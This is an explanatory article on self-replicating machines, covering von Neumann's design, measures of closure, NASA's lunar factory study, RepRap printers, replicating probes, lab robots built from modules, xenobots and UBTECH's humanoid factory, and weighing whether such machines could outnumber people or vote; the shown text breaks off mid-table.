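# Self-replicating robots: whether they could outnumber people, and what machine voters would change

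## What a self-replicating machine is, and the argument about numbers

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or group of machines that builds a working copy of itself, which can do the same. Because each copy also builds copies, the population can double repeatedly. If the copies could not build anything, the total would grow only as fast as the original could build them. Since the nineteenth century, writers have worried that self-replicating machines would displace people. A political version of this worry is that if machines could vote, a large enough population of them would win every election.

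The machines behind this worry mostly do not exist yet. In *The Next Evolution*, a chapter of their history of the idea, Taylor and Dorin (2020) noted that nobody had built the large mechanical replicators that early writers imagined.

### What counts as copying

An ordinary factory is not a self-replicating machine, even if it is full of robots and makes robots. A machine shop with a dozen or so different tools can cut nearly every part of those tools, and historians of engineering have sometimes said that machine tools "reproduce themselves", but people direct the cutting and assemble the parts. The shop can reproduce only together with its staff, so the number of shops cannot double faster than people can be found to staff the new ones.

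A whole factory that ran without people could count as one replicator. Taylor and Dorin describe a possible "swarm-like" system of thousands or millions of machines that reproduces collectively, though no single machine could copy itself on its own. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had a similar idea for a self-reproducing workshop.

Modules that snap together are a harder case. In 1959, Lionel Penrose's *Self-Reproducing Machines*, published in Scientific American, described simple units that join into larger units, which then form copies of themselves from loose units. This is copying, but Penrose did most of the construction beforehand by shaping the units to hook together correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose design is described below, warned that choosing parts that are too large and too capable defines the problem away.

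Self-replication is a matter of degree because, on Taylor and Dorin's account, reproduction is always an interaction between the thing being copied and its surroundings. A machine can be simpler if it leaves more of the work to the laws of physics and a helpful environment, but a machine that controls more of the process can reproduce in more kinds of places. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a long survey of replicators in hardware, reports a scale of self-replication from Taylor's doctoral thesis. At one end the machine carries explicit instructions for its own reproduction, and at the other the procedure is implicit in the physics of its world. So it is usually better to ask how much outside help a machine needs to copy itself than whether it is self-replicating. Engineers use "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that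 a replicating system supplies, and "vitamins" for the parts it must be given, such as a chip or a motor.

A computer worm copies itself across a network very quickly, but it copies only a pattern, onto hardware that people have already built and plugged in. *Book Review* (Sipper, 2005), an assessment of Freitas and Merkle's survey, divides a century of research into two tracks, the copying of information and the copying of physical machinery. Most researchers have worked on the first. According to Scientific American, physical self-replication proved so difficult that most people study it in simulated worlds, where they need not worry about energy or construction. Success in a simulation is evidence about the logic of self-replication, but it is little evidence about factories.

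### Von Neumann's design

In the late 1940s von Neumann wanted machines complicated enough to take on hard scientific and engineering problems, and he looked to biology for a way to get them. He found two conflicting intuitions. Living things make others as complicated as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complicated ones. Machines seem to make only things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another must contain the whole plan for it and the means to carry out that plan. By that reasoning, each generation of machines should be simpler than the last, and copying should eventually stop.

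By 1948 he had an abstract design that gets round this. In Freitas and Merkle's restatement it has four parts:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives, using parts from a stockroom;
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description without acting on it;
- a controller, C, which switches A and B on in turn;
- a description, a tape that specifies how to build A, B and C.

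The notation φ(X) means the tape that describes a machine X. The original machine is (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), and it reproduces as follows.

1. C switches on B, which duplicates the tape. There is now one machine with two identical tapes.
2. C switches on A, which reads a tape as a list of orders and builds a second A + B + C. The new machine is complete except that it has no tape.
3. C ties the spare tape to the new machine and lets it go. There are now two of (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), and either can start again.

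This avoids an endless regress. If the tape had to describe the entire machine, including the tape, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain a description of that description, and so on. Von Neumann also explained the problem in terms of size. In a later version of the design, set on a grid of squares, the tape needs an entry for every square of the machine and a comma between entries. A machine that fills N squares therefore needs a tape of at least 2N + 12 squares, which cannot fit inside the N squares it describes.

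He solved this by leaving the tape out of the description, so φ(A + B + C) specifies only the three mechanisms. The copier duplicates the tape for the offspring mark by mark, without interpreting it, and so stays the same size however long the tape gets. Freitas and Merkle quote an explanation by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machinery, that the machine reads its instructions twice, once as commands to carry out and once as data to copy. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, compares the machine to an enormous Lego kit that can read, carry out and copy its own instruction manual, which is also built from Lego.

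Instead of using a tape, a machine might examine its own body and copy what it finds. Von Neumann thought this would probably fail. To identify a working part, the machine would have to stimulate it, which would set off other parts and change the original during the inspection. A tape avoids this problem because it stays the same while it is read.

The scheme also lets a replicator build other machines. If the description includes a further machine D, such as a tractor, then (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) produces a D as well as a copy of the replicator. The tape can also pick up errors. An error in the part that describes A, B or C will usually leave the offspring sterile. An error in the part that describes D gives a replicator that makes a slightly different D and passes the difference on to its descendants, which is a crude form of heredity.

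Biologists later found much the same arrangement in cells. Freitas and Merkle match ribosomes (which build proteins) and their supporting machinery to the constructor, the enzyme DNA polymerase to the copier, the molecules that switch genes on and off to the controller, and DNA to the tape. A cell both interprets its DNA and copies it without interpreting it. The match is loose in places because cells have complications that the design lacks.

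Von Neumann showed that it is logically possible for a machine to copy itself without loss. His universal constructor can build any machine that its kinds of parts allow, which is more than self-replication requires. Barry McMullin, whom Freitas and Merkle cite, considers this absurd overkill.

Von Neumann's design leaves much of the engineering unresolved. In the physical version, a machine sits in a "sea" of ready-made parts of perhaps eight kinds, including girders, muscles, switches and organs that weld or cut. It picks up a part, tests what it is, throws it back if it is the wrong one, and tries again. Estimates of the number of parts in one machine ranged from hundreds of thousands to millions. Von Neumann deliberately set aside the question of where the parts come from. He also put off the question of energy, which might be settled later by adding a battery as a ninth kind of part,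 and he made no provision for repair. He died in 1957 without having fully designed this machine or built it. The grid version was worked out further on paper, but one machine with its tape takes up roughly 200,000 squares, and according to Taylor and Dorin, the first computer implementation, which was somewhat simplified, appeared only in 1995.

### Three kinds of replicator, and a short history

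*Artificial life* (Gershenson and Čejková, 2021), a survey of attempts to make lifelike systems, sorts replicators into three kinds. A standard-replicator only builds copies of itself. An evo-replicator can also evolve by natural selection. A maker-replicator produces other goods besides copies of itself. The kinds overlap, and von Neumann's design belongs to all three.

An argument about numbers requires only the standard kind of replicator. The commercial interest is in maker-replicators, which Taylor and Dorin see as attractive because their output grows exponentially from a fixed initial cost. The old fear of displacement is mainly about evo-replicators, and many people who work on maker-replicators try to keep evolution out of their designs because it could lead to unplanned behaviour.

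Self-replicating machines appeared in fiction before mathematicians studied them. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) speculated about machines that reproduce as a group, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), the source of the word "robot", described an island factory that makes artificial workers. Of the early writers whom Taylor and Dorin review, only Čapek gives much thought to whether people might control the robots' reproduction. Von Neumann lectured on his design in 1948 and 1949, and an article by John Kemeny in *Scientific American* brought it to a wide public in 1955. A year later, Edward Moore's *Artificial Living Plants* (1956) made what Freitas and Merkle call the first known proposal for a practical use. Moore's "plant" would not need the stockroom. It would draw raw materials from air, water and soil, take its energy from sunlight, refine the materials, make parts and assemble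 a duplicate. The machines would start at the seashore, where the supply of chemicals is good, and people would later harvest them for what they contained. In the 1980s Drexler's *Engines of Creation* described replicators at the scale of molecules, which brought the fear of "gray goo", tiny replicators that consume everything within reach. Freitas and Merkle's 2004 survey gathered the scattered designs and counted 137 dimensions along which a replicator can vary.

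### The four steps

The argument that multiplying machines will change society runs like this:

1. Copying: machines can build working copies of themselves.
2. Exponential growth: the copies build copies, so the population keeps doubling.
3. No early limit: nothing stops the doubling before machines outnumber people.
4. Political weight: a population that large changes society, above all if its members can vote.

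Each can fail independently of the others. Copying, for example, can fail because of a single part. If every new robot needs a chip that only a human-run plant can make, the robots can multiply only as fast as the plant supplies chips, however well they do everything else.

Machines can build other machines without their numbers growing exponentially. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 robots a year and the robots never build a factory. After ten years it has made 100,000 robots, and in the eleventh year it makes another 10,000. Suppose instead that every factory, including each new one, builds another factory every year. Starting from one factory, there are 1,024 after ten years. Replication time is the time one replicator needs to build one copy of itself. Doubling time is the time a population, or a yearly output, takes to double. The two are equal in this example because nothing breaks down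 and no factory waits for materials.

Every growing population has a carrying capacity, the largest number that the available energy, material and space can sustain. For machines to outnumber people, their carrying capacity only has to be above eight billion, and they need enough time to pass that number before laws or a lack of buyers stops their growth.

Outnumbering people would not in itself give robots political power, just as it gives chickens none. A robot that somebody owns adds to the owner's wealth and perhaps influence, but it cannot vote. Giving it a vote would take more than one change in law. Legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, would not be enough, because it does not include citizenship or a vote. Companies, for example, are legal persons, but that status does not make them citizens or voters.

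A good part of the worry about robots outnumbering people and machines swinging elections would remain even if robots could not copy themselves. Factories run by people have made more mobile phones than there are people, and could in principle make that many robots. Software that had the vote could swing an election without any robot bodies.

### Outnumber in what sense

The crossover is the moment when the number of robots equals the number of people, and its date depends heavily on what counts as a robot. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts industrial robots, which are programmable, automatically controlled arms and similar manipulators used in industry. This count excludes self-navigating vacuum cleaners, though most buyers would call them robots. Forecasts often concern humanoids, which are robots of roughly human shape built to work where people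 work. These are three different populations, and a crossover in vacuum cleaners would be little guide to the future of work or parliaments.

Comparing the number of robots with the number of people means counting the stock of robots, which is the number in existence, rather than production, which is the number made in a year. Because robots wear out, the stock can stop growing even when yearly production is high.

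If machines have minds, the number of minds is what matters for elections. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software and can therefore be copied, with or without a robot body. It would multiply the way a computer worm does, limited by the supply of computers rather than steel, so there could be more or fewer digital minds than robots. One computer might run many minds that have no bodies. Ten thousand warehouse robots under a single control program would count as perhaps one voter, if the program is a mind at all.

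## What a machine must make to copy itself, and how far 3D printers get

Von Neumann gave his machine a stockroom full of finished parts. A real machine would have to make those parts or get them from somebody. Closure, the share that it supplies for itself, comes in four forms:

- parts: can the machine make every component that it contains?
- materials: can it obtain the metals, plastics and chemicals that the components require?
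- energy: can it generate enough power, in a usable form, to run the work?
- information: can it direct the work without instructions from outside?

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) treats parts and materials together as "matter closure". A machine can have high closure of one kind and low closure of another. For example, a factory on the Moon that dug its own ore and made all its own parts, but took its orders from operators on Earth, would have full closure in everything except information. A machine with full closure still takes in ore and sunlight from outside, but it collects them itself.

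According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper on lunar replicators, a machine reaches full closure only if it can make all its components and every tool used to make them. Making a gear requires a cutter, making the cutter requires a furnace, the furnace needs a heat-proof lining, and it isn't obvious that the list ever ends.

According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list of parts a machine must make to copy itself stays finite if each part requires, on average, less than one new part to make it. If the average is one or more, the list grows forever and the machine can never make all its own parts. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 parts and each part requires an average of r new ones, each of which requires r more. The final list has 1,000/(1 − r) parts, which is 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9, so a design can meet the condition and still need an enormous number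 of parts. Industry on Earth, with people working in it, can reproduce all its own machines because they include the ones that make all the others. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the smallest self-sufficient set of machines was unknown.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) add that a machine that can make every part must also make enough of each, and make them fast enough. If a copy contains 10,000 ball bearings and the machine makes one a day, the first copy will take 27 years.

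### High by weight, low by kind

Claims about closure usually give a percentage, which depends on what people count. Here is an invented parts list for a 100-kilogram machine that makes its own frame, brackets and gears and gets everything else from outside.

| Kind of part | Pieces | Total mass (kg) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame beams and plates | 12 | 60 | made |
| Brackets and covers | 20 | 24 | made |
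| Gears | 8 | 6 | made |
| Motors | 6 | 6 | supplied |
| Bearings | 12 | 2 | supplied |
| Cables | 10 | 1 | supplied |
| Sensors | 10 | 0.5 | supplied |
| Control boards | 2 | 0.5 | supplied |

This machine makes 90% of itself by mass, 50% by number of pieces and 38% by kind of part (three kinds out of eight). The 38% is generous because it counts a control board as one kind of part, although the board contains many kinds of component. If each of those were counted separately, closure by kind would fall to a few per cent, while closure by mass would stay at 90%.

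Mass is the sensible measure for a space mission, since launch costs depend on it. But it is a misleading measure of whether machines could multiply without people, because a machine missing half a kilogram of control boards is as unable to copy itself as one missing sixty kilograms of steel.

The missing parts tend to be light and hard to make. Freitas and Gilbreath cite earlier studies of space manufacturing that put attainable closure at 90–96%. The remaining 4–10% would be supplied as vitamins, namely microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Those studies covered factories that make particular products, which is easier than making another factory.

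A bearing weighs very little, but its balls have to be hard and almost perfectly round, which takes special steel, heat treatment and fine grinding. A motor needs copper windings, insulation, magnetic material and a shaft that turns freely. Chips are even harder to make. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2012) point out in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* that making electronics takes heavy, advanced equipment, which would absorb much of a small industry's resources each time the industry copied itself. Adding a chip plant to the machine would remove one vitamin (a part the machine can't make itself) but add a long list of parts to make, many of them more precise than any of the existing ones.

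Raw materials behave in a similar way. Freitas and Zachary calculate how much soil a factory must process to get enough of an element n:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the finished machine, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemistry extracts. Rₙ is the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of machine. Suppose 98% of a machine consists of common elements for which Rₙ is at most 2, and the other 2% is a scarce element for which Rₙ is 100. From 2 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, the factory gets all it needs of the common elements and a fiftieth of what it needs of the scarce one, so its closure is 98.04%. To reach 100%, it has to dig fifty times as much soil.

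### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed plan for a complete replicator came from a ten-week summer study that NASA ran with the American Society for Engineering Education at Santa Clara University in 1980. The team designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-tonne "seed", unfold into a disc 120 metres across, and then either expand or build a separate copy. Freitas and Zachary divide the factory into eight subsystems, and Freitas and Gilbreath estimate their masses.

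| Subsystem | What it does | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | radio stations by which robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | separates soil into elements and chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | casts and machines parts | 0.1–20.4 |
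| Assembly | stores parts, fits them together, carries out repairs | 6.1–7.2 |
| Central computer | schedules and controls everything | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | a roof of solar cells that supplies the power | 22 |
| Total | | 63.1–145.6 |

Mining robots would strip soil from a circular pit around the factory and tip it into hoppers. The chemical plant would separate the minerals and leach them with hydrofluoric acid to extract the metals and other elements. A casting robot would make moulds, furnaces would fill them with molten basalt, iron or aluminium, and lasers would trim the castings to size. Finished parts would go to a warehouse. Assembly robots would request the parts they needed and put them together, and mobile robots would carry the assembled products to the edge of the disc and install them.

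The team chose the one-year replication time as a trial value, as it had the 100 tonnes, rather than deriving it from the speed of the machinery. It then sized the subsystems to make 100 tonnes of their own components in a working year. The seed would first need another working year to unpack. In the study's growth schedule, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle during the long lunar night.

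The team assumed that mining, chemistry, casting, assembly, inspection, repair and scheduling could all run without people. Freitas and Zachary required the technology to be at least conceivable after two decades of dedicated research. One of the most automated machine shops they could point to, at Ingersoll-Rand, had six computer-controlled machine tools that could make about 500 different parts, but it still needed three operators and a supervisor on each shift. They allowed that if the factory could not be fully automated, people could steer it remotely from Earth, or live in it and help.

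Freitas and Gilbreath call feasibility "tentatively" demonstrated and describe their numbers as crude estimates. That caution is fair, since the upper figure for the chemical plant is five times the lower one. The estimates are weakest for electronics. The study lists three tonnes of equipment for making them, but in brackets, and the totals add up only if that figure is left out. So the 100-tonne seed, which nobody has built, is best read as a rough size for a factory that makes its own heavy parts. Whether it could also make its own chips is an open question.

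### Starting with an incomplete machine

A later NASA group, Metzger and colleagues, thought the seed could be much smaller if the first equipment landed did not have to copy itself. They proposed raising its closure over several generations. The second generation would be cruder than the first because it would be built on the Moon out of poor materials. They compared it to machinery of the 1700s. Later generations would advance through the equivalents of the 1800s and 1900s in a few decades, with engineers on Earth supplying the designs.

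The plan's pace depends on electronics. The first generation arrives from Earth complete. The second makes its own structures and imports its electronics in finished boxes. The third makes circuit boards and imports only the chips. The fourth builds large equipment such as lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the fifth uses them to make chips. Only the sixth makes everything locally. Metzger and colleagues insist on full local production because imports that cost little for ten machines become unaffordable for a population that keeps doubling. They calculate that within a few decades even tiny chips would cost too much to launch.

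They also drop the idea that each machine or site should be able to copy itself. One laboratory on the Moon could make chips for every other site, much as a few plants supply chips to factories on Earth. They avoid the word "self-replicator" for this reason, though the whole industry would still count as one in the sense used here if it could build another like it.

In their model, 12 tonnes of equipment, landed over about 20 years, grows into 156 tonnes of industry with 60 humanoid robots. With faster manufacturing and 41 tonnes landed, it can reach 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 humanoids. That is more than 250 times the mass, so the model is very sensitive to its inputs. It also leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of operating the machines from Earth. The generations of equipment are only sketched, and the step from importing chips to making them depends on a forecast that,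 after a couple more decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth.

*Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, also proposes a 100-tonne factory, but one that starts as a 10-tonne seed and grows to full size before it replicates. This cuts the launch cost, but the mature factory must still be able to make all the same things.

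### RepRap and other printers

Most of this exists only on paper, but 3D printers are cheap and common, and some print parts for more printers. A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a computer file, so one machine can make many different shapes without a new mould or cutting tool for each. This helps with closure because a system needs fewer special machines to copy itself.

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in the mid-2000s to develop a printer that could make as many of its own parts as possible. The name is short for "replicating rapid prototyper". A RepRap pushes a plastic filament through a heated nozzle, and motors move the nozzle and the bed it prints on so that the molten plastic builds up in layers. It reproduces like this:

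1. The owner downloads the design files, which the project gives away.
2. The printer makes the plastic pieces of a second printer, mostly the brackets, clamps and blocks that hold the rest together.
3. The owner buys the other parts: motors, steel rods, belts, bearings, a heated nozzle, circuit boards, a power supply, and a large bag of nuts and bolts.
4. The owner assembles and wires the new printer, loads its software and calibrates it.

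In May 2008, at Bath, a RepRap 3D printer built around parts printed by another RepRap began printing parts for a third. Workshops all over the world have since continued this chain of copies, with a person involved in making each one.

By the RepRap project's own count, its printer made roughly half of its own parts. The count goes by number of pieces and leaves out nuts, bolts and washers because they are cheap and available almost anywhere. A printer contains so many of them that including them would lower the share considerably. The count also treats a circuit board as one piece, the same as a plastic clamp. The figure is a valid measure of how much of a printer an owner can avoid buying, but a poor measure of how close the printer is to copying itself without human help.

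A RepRap does worse on the other forms of closure. Its filament comes from a chemical factory and its electricity from a wall socket. Its files come from people, though the files are at least as easy to copy as von Neumann's tape.

Printers that work in metal extend the range of parts. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) compare printing methods partly by how easily the printer itself could be copied. Laser powder-bed printers, which melt a thin layer of powder at a time, make strong metal parts, but the ones they consider weigh over 100 kilograms and draw about a kilowatt. The laser and its optics would have to come from elsewhere. A metal-extrusion printer, which is closer to a RepRap, squeezes out metal powder mixed with a binder. Heating then burns off the binder and fuses the powder into solid metal. The small one they choose weighs 5 kilograms and draws 50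 watts. But its parts shrink when heated, and they come out rough and are weaker in some directions than in others.

Circuits and motors are further behind. Borgue and Hein report that printers for solar cells and electronics exist but are complex and weigh more than 100 kilograms, so copying one would take better manufacturing than the printer itself offers. In 2024 engineers at MIT used an ordinary extrusion printer to make fuses and simple logic gates from copper-filled plastic, without semiconductors, which is a step towards a printer that makes some of its own controls. These devices are so much larger and slower than the transistors on a chip that it would be hopeless to build a processor out of them. Motors are difficult because a printer has to combine conductors, insulation and magnetic material in one object, and most printers handle only one or two materials at a time. In 2026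 the processor and memory that run a home printer still come from specialised chip plants, and its owner still buys the motors and bearings.

### A probe that would copy most of itself

Borgue and Hein use the small metal printer in a concept for a space probe that partly replicates itself. The probe would weigh under 100 kilograms and work among the asteroids, since landing on and leaving a moon or planet would take too much fuel and too strong a structure. A robotic arm would scoop up material from metallic asteroids for the metal powder and from carbon-rich ones for the binder. The printer would make mostly flat parts, which the same arm would assemble. Computers, sensors, radios and solar cells would come from Earth, with the first probe carrying spare sets for its copies. People on Earth would handle some of the navigation.

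They estimate that such a probe could replicate about 70% of its mass, and thought in 2020 that one could be built and launched within ten years. In their mass breakdown, the probe makes 47 of its 70 kilograms, or 67%.

The list behind the figure shows the difference between counting components by mass and counting them by kind. Borgue and Hein sort the components into 13 groups, of which the probe makes six and receives seven. The six cover structures, mechanical parts and a few simple items such as antennas and connectors. One of the seven covers all the computers, chips, control systems, sensors and radios, so the probe's share would be far lower if every kind of component were counted separately.

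Even the figure of 47 kilograms seems too high. It counts all of the mining equipment (40 kilograms) and the printer (5 kilograms), plus about 2 kilograms of structural parts for the power and propulsion systems. But the mining equipment and the printer both contain circuits, cables and electrical parts that Borgue and Hein list as coming from Earth. Most of what the probe can copy is the equipment it uses for copying. The rest of the spacecraft weighs 25 kilograms, and the probe can make only about 2 of those.

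This is why the savings come slowly. At 70% replication, each new probe still needs about 21 kilograms of parts from Earth, while a complete conventional probe weighs 25. Copying stops when the spare sets of these parts run out. Borgue and Hein calculate that the replicating design becomes cheaper to launch after about 17 replications. That number falls to 7 at 75% replication, 5 at 80% and 4 at 90%. These figures cover only launch costs, and a replicating probe would probably cost more to develop.

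### Disorder and copying errors

Gregory Chirikjian, a roboticist who has worked on self-replicating machines since the early 2000s, has tried to put the difficulty of replication into mathematics. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, begins with a trade-off. A machine that can start from simple inputs has to be complex, and a complex machine is harder to copy. He defines a "degree of self-replication":

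degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system / complexity of its parts

Where the parts vary, Chirikjian uses the most complicated one that the machine receives. If complexity is simply the number of solid pieces, a robot that snaps together five ready-made modules of 200 pieces each scores 1,000/200, or 5, while one that assembles the same 1,000 pieces individually scores 1,000. Chirikjian puts a bacterium's score in the millions, because it builds itself from small molecules, and those of artificial replicators so far in the tens or hundreds. A robot that relies on complex vitamins rightly scores low. If it receives a chip with a billion features, and features count as pieces, the chip accounts for nearly all of the robot's complexity and the score drops to about 1.

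Replication also gets harder as the parts get more disordered, and Chirikjian measures disorder by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible arrangement. If all arrangements are equally likely, H is just the logarithm of their number. Take a flat part that could lie in any of 1,000 places on a tray, pointing in any of 360 directions. It has 360,000 possible arrangements, or about 18.5 bits of entropy. Once it is in its one correct place the entropy is zero. The robot has to remove the difference, by looking, gripping and turning, and it has to do so again for every part. A machine that receives its parts in neat racks has much less to do, but only because somebody else has already done the sorting.

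Good design makes the job easier. A square part fits in four orientations where an irregular one fits in only one, which saves two bits. A cube fits in 24, and a ball fits in any orientation. The robot can also push loose parts into a bowl or cage so that it has less space to search. Factories have long used these methods, and Chirikjian adds a way to quantify how much each one helps a replicator.

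The last difficulty Chirikjian raises is the build-up of errors. If a mould makes a casting, and that casting is used to make the next mould, random flaws accumulate with each round. Symmetry offers a partial check. For example, a machine can detect a dent in a wheel by comparing one side with the other, and correct it without needing the original. Chirikjian still expects that copies would almost always work less well over the generations, whatever the correction method. His argument is theoretical, and he reports no experiment that measures how fast they would decline.

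A printer avoids part of the problem because it works from a file that doesn't wear out, but it can still pass on its own inaccuracies. If its frame is slightly out of square, it prints parts that are slightly out of square, and those go into the frame of the next printer. RepRap owners correct these errors by measuring and adjusting the new machine with rulers and gauges that the printer didn't make. Printers that copied themselves without owners would also have to make a reliable standard of length.

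Chirikjian doesn't think decline would be bad. For mining in space, he writes, it would be tremendous if each original machine led to 10 or 100 before replication stopped. He also likes vitamins as a safety measure, since machines that depend on an imported part cannot multiply out of control. Replicators of this sort would not outnumber people by themselves. If each original led to 100 machines, somebody would have to build 80 million originals to match the world's eight billion people.

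### What a printer leaves undone

A 3D printer does part of the work of one subsystem of the lunar factory, fabrication, which accounts for between 0.1 and 20 tonnes of the design. It doesn't mine or refine its materials, and the mining robots and chemical plant that would do so weigh between 20 and 81 tonnes in the NASA estimates. A RepRap doesn't need them because the plastics industry supplies its filament.

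The printer doesn't repair itself. When a nozzle clogs or a belt snaps, it stops until someone fixes it, even if it could have printed some of the replacement parts beforehand. The NASA team set aside a total of four tonnes of mobile robots for assembly and repair, because a population that can't repair its machines has to keep building new ones just to stay the same size.

A printer also doesn't assemble the parts it makes. It can print every bracket for its successor, but someone still has to put them together. Of the jobs a printer leaves undone, assembly is the one robots have come closest to doing for themselves, though in the laboratory they have done it with ready-made modules.

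## Robots that have built robots, in laboratories and in factories

In laboratories, a few robots have assembled copies of themselves from modules that people made and laid out for them. These modules were nearly as complicated as the robots themselves. In factories, robots do part of the work of making more robots from much simpler parts, but the production lines also need staff and suppliers, and no factory has produced another factory.

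In *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems*, Alattas, Patel and Sobh (2017) distinguish self-reproduction from two similar processes, self-assembly and automatic manufacturing. In self-assembly, loose units join into a larger structure by following built-in rules. For example, square modules with electromagnets, built in 2004, joined into an L shape and then rearranged themselves into a line. In automatic manufacturing, machines make a product. Neither process has to produce something that can itself make things. A self-reproducing robot has to make a working robot, and Alattas and colleagues call it a self-replicator only if the new robot is an exact replica.

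### Copies made from modules

Alattas and colleagues describe robots that reproduce from "an infinite supply of parts". In practice this means a dispenser, a fixed spot where a new module appears each time a robot takes one away. They list four ways to build a copy from it:

- direct reproduction: one robot fetches modules and builds the copy from the ground up;
- multi-parent reproduction: several robots share the work, with one placing modules and another joining them;
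- self-assisted reproduction: the half-built copy moves itself about to help with its own construction;
- multi-stage reproduction: the robots first need a temporary scaffold, which they later throw away or use again.

Chirikjian's group at Johns Hopkins University built several prototypes from Lego robot kits in the early 2000s. A person steered the earliest ones by remote control. By 2003 the group had a robot that worked alone. It followed lines on the floor to large subassemblies that people had set out, and pushed them together to make a second robot. The robot had very little searching or sorting to do, because the lines and fixed positions removed most of the disorder that Chirikjian later measured as entropy.

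In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot that could copy itself, using identical cubes about 10 centimetres across. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other, electromagnets to grip its neighbours and a small computer that holds the building instructions. A tower of four cubes can bend over, pick up a loose cube, swing round and put it down somewhere else. One such tower built another in about two and a half minutes, while people put new cubes at the pick-up points. The new tower helped by bending to receive its last cubes.

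Two and a half minutes is a very short replication time, but it excludes the time needed to make the cubes. If every tower kept copying itself at that speed, one tower would become nearly 17 million in an hour, and somebody would have to supply about 67 million cubes, each with its own motor and computer. A tower of four cubes is only four times as complicated as a single cube, so it scores 4 on Chirikjian's degree of self-replication, while a bacterium scores in the millions.

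Amira Abdel-Rahman, Neil Gershenfeld and colleagues at MIT used more general-purpose parts in 2022. Their building blocks are open lattice cells that pass electrical power and data to each other. Some cells are only structural, while others contain motors. A short chain of cells makes a robot that walks like an inchworm over the structure it is building and adds cells to it. The same cells can form a beam, another robot of the same size or a larger robot. Software plans the work, including when to build more robots before continuing with the structure. The hardware was a proof of concept, and large swarms existed only in simulation. The group said at the time that a fully autonomous system was still years away.

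A Columbia University group that includes Lipson has worked on robots that grow. Their paper, *Robot Metabolism* (2024), describes Truss Links, motorised bars that lengthen, shorten and connect at their magnetic ends. A robot made of these bars can add loose ones or take bars from other robots, and it can recover its shape after an impact knocks it apart. In the experiment closest to reproduction, a robot shaped like a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base) with one extra bar helped links lying flat on the ground fold up into another tetrahedron. The new robot lacked the extra bar, so it wasn't an exact copy.

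In all the physical experiments, people operated the links from a keyboard, either sending commands to particular links or starting scripts that ran through a fixed series of movements without checking the results. The system therefore falls short of the closure a replicator needs in information as well as parts. *Robot Metabolism* describes a future with "self-sustaining robot ecologies", provided they have a continued supply of robot material.

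### Copies made from frog cells

Xenobots are small clumps of living frog cells that can move about and make copies of themselves. In experiments published in 2021, researchers put clumps of roughly 3,000 cells into a dish with tens of thousands of loose cells. As the clumps swam, they swept loose cells into piles. The larger piles stuck together and, in about five days, developed into clumps that could swim and gather cells themselves. The researchers eventually got this copying to continue for more generations than it had at first.

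Round clumps produced at most two generations. The researchers then used computer simulations to search for a better shape and found one that was roughly a C. Clumps they cut into this shape collected cells more effectively and produced up to four generations.

This is called kinematic self-replication because the clump copies itself by moving material around, not by dividing or giving birth. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, an article on biological systems as machines, compares it to von Neumann's dream of a machine that assembles copies of itself from material it finds. It adds that the cells have no genetic modifications and that the material is loose cells introduced into the clumps' surroundings, so people still supply the parts. A cell is also a far more complicated part than a motor or a chip. Once swept together, the cells do most of the remaining construction themselves, by sticking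 to their neighbours and growing the hairs that make the new clump swim.

It's debatable whether the xenobot is a robot at all. Four of the scientists involved give their own definitions in *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues. Kriegman calls the xenobot a self-replicating robot, while Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" because it isn't a technical description. The label matters less to the argument about numbers than the supply of cells, because the copying stops without new ones. These experiments give no reason to think the method would work with steel and motors.

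### UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou

Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer of industrial robots, has used its own robot arms to help build more arms for decades. In 2026, companies opened factories to build humanoid robots, and in at least one of them the company's own mobile robots do some of the work.

UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, opened its factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September. According to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026), the factory can produce 10,000 industrial humanoids a year and complete one every ten minutes. The company calls this "robots building robots", but its own description, reported in Global Times's *‘Robots building robots’*, is more modest. Wheeled Cruzr robots load and unload pallets and handle materials. Final assembly uses other equipment, including collaborative robots, which are arms designed to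 work safely next to people.

The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, adds that people and specialised machines still do much of the precision assembly. Each humanoid has more than 2,000 screws, which the arms help workers tighten, according to *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, an article on the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức. Together, these accounts give roughly the following division of labour.

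| Job | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Loading and unloading pallets, handling materials | Cruzr robots |
| Moving goods between areas | driverless vehicles and forklifts |
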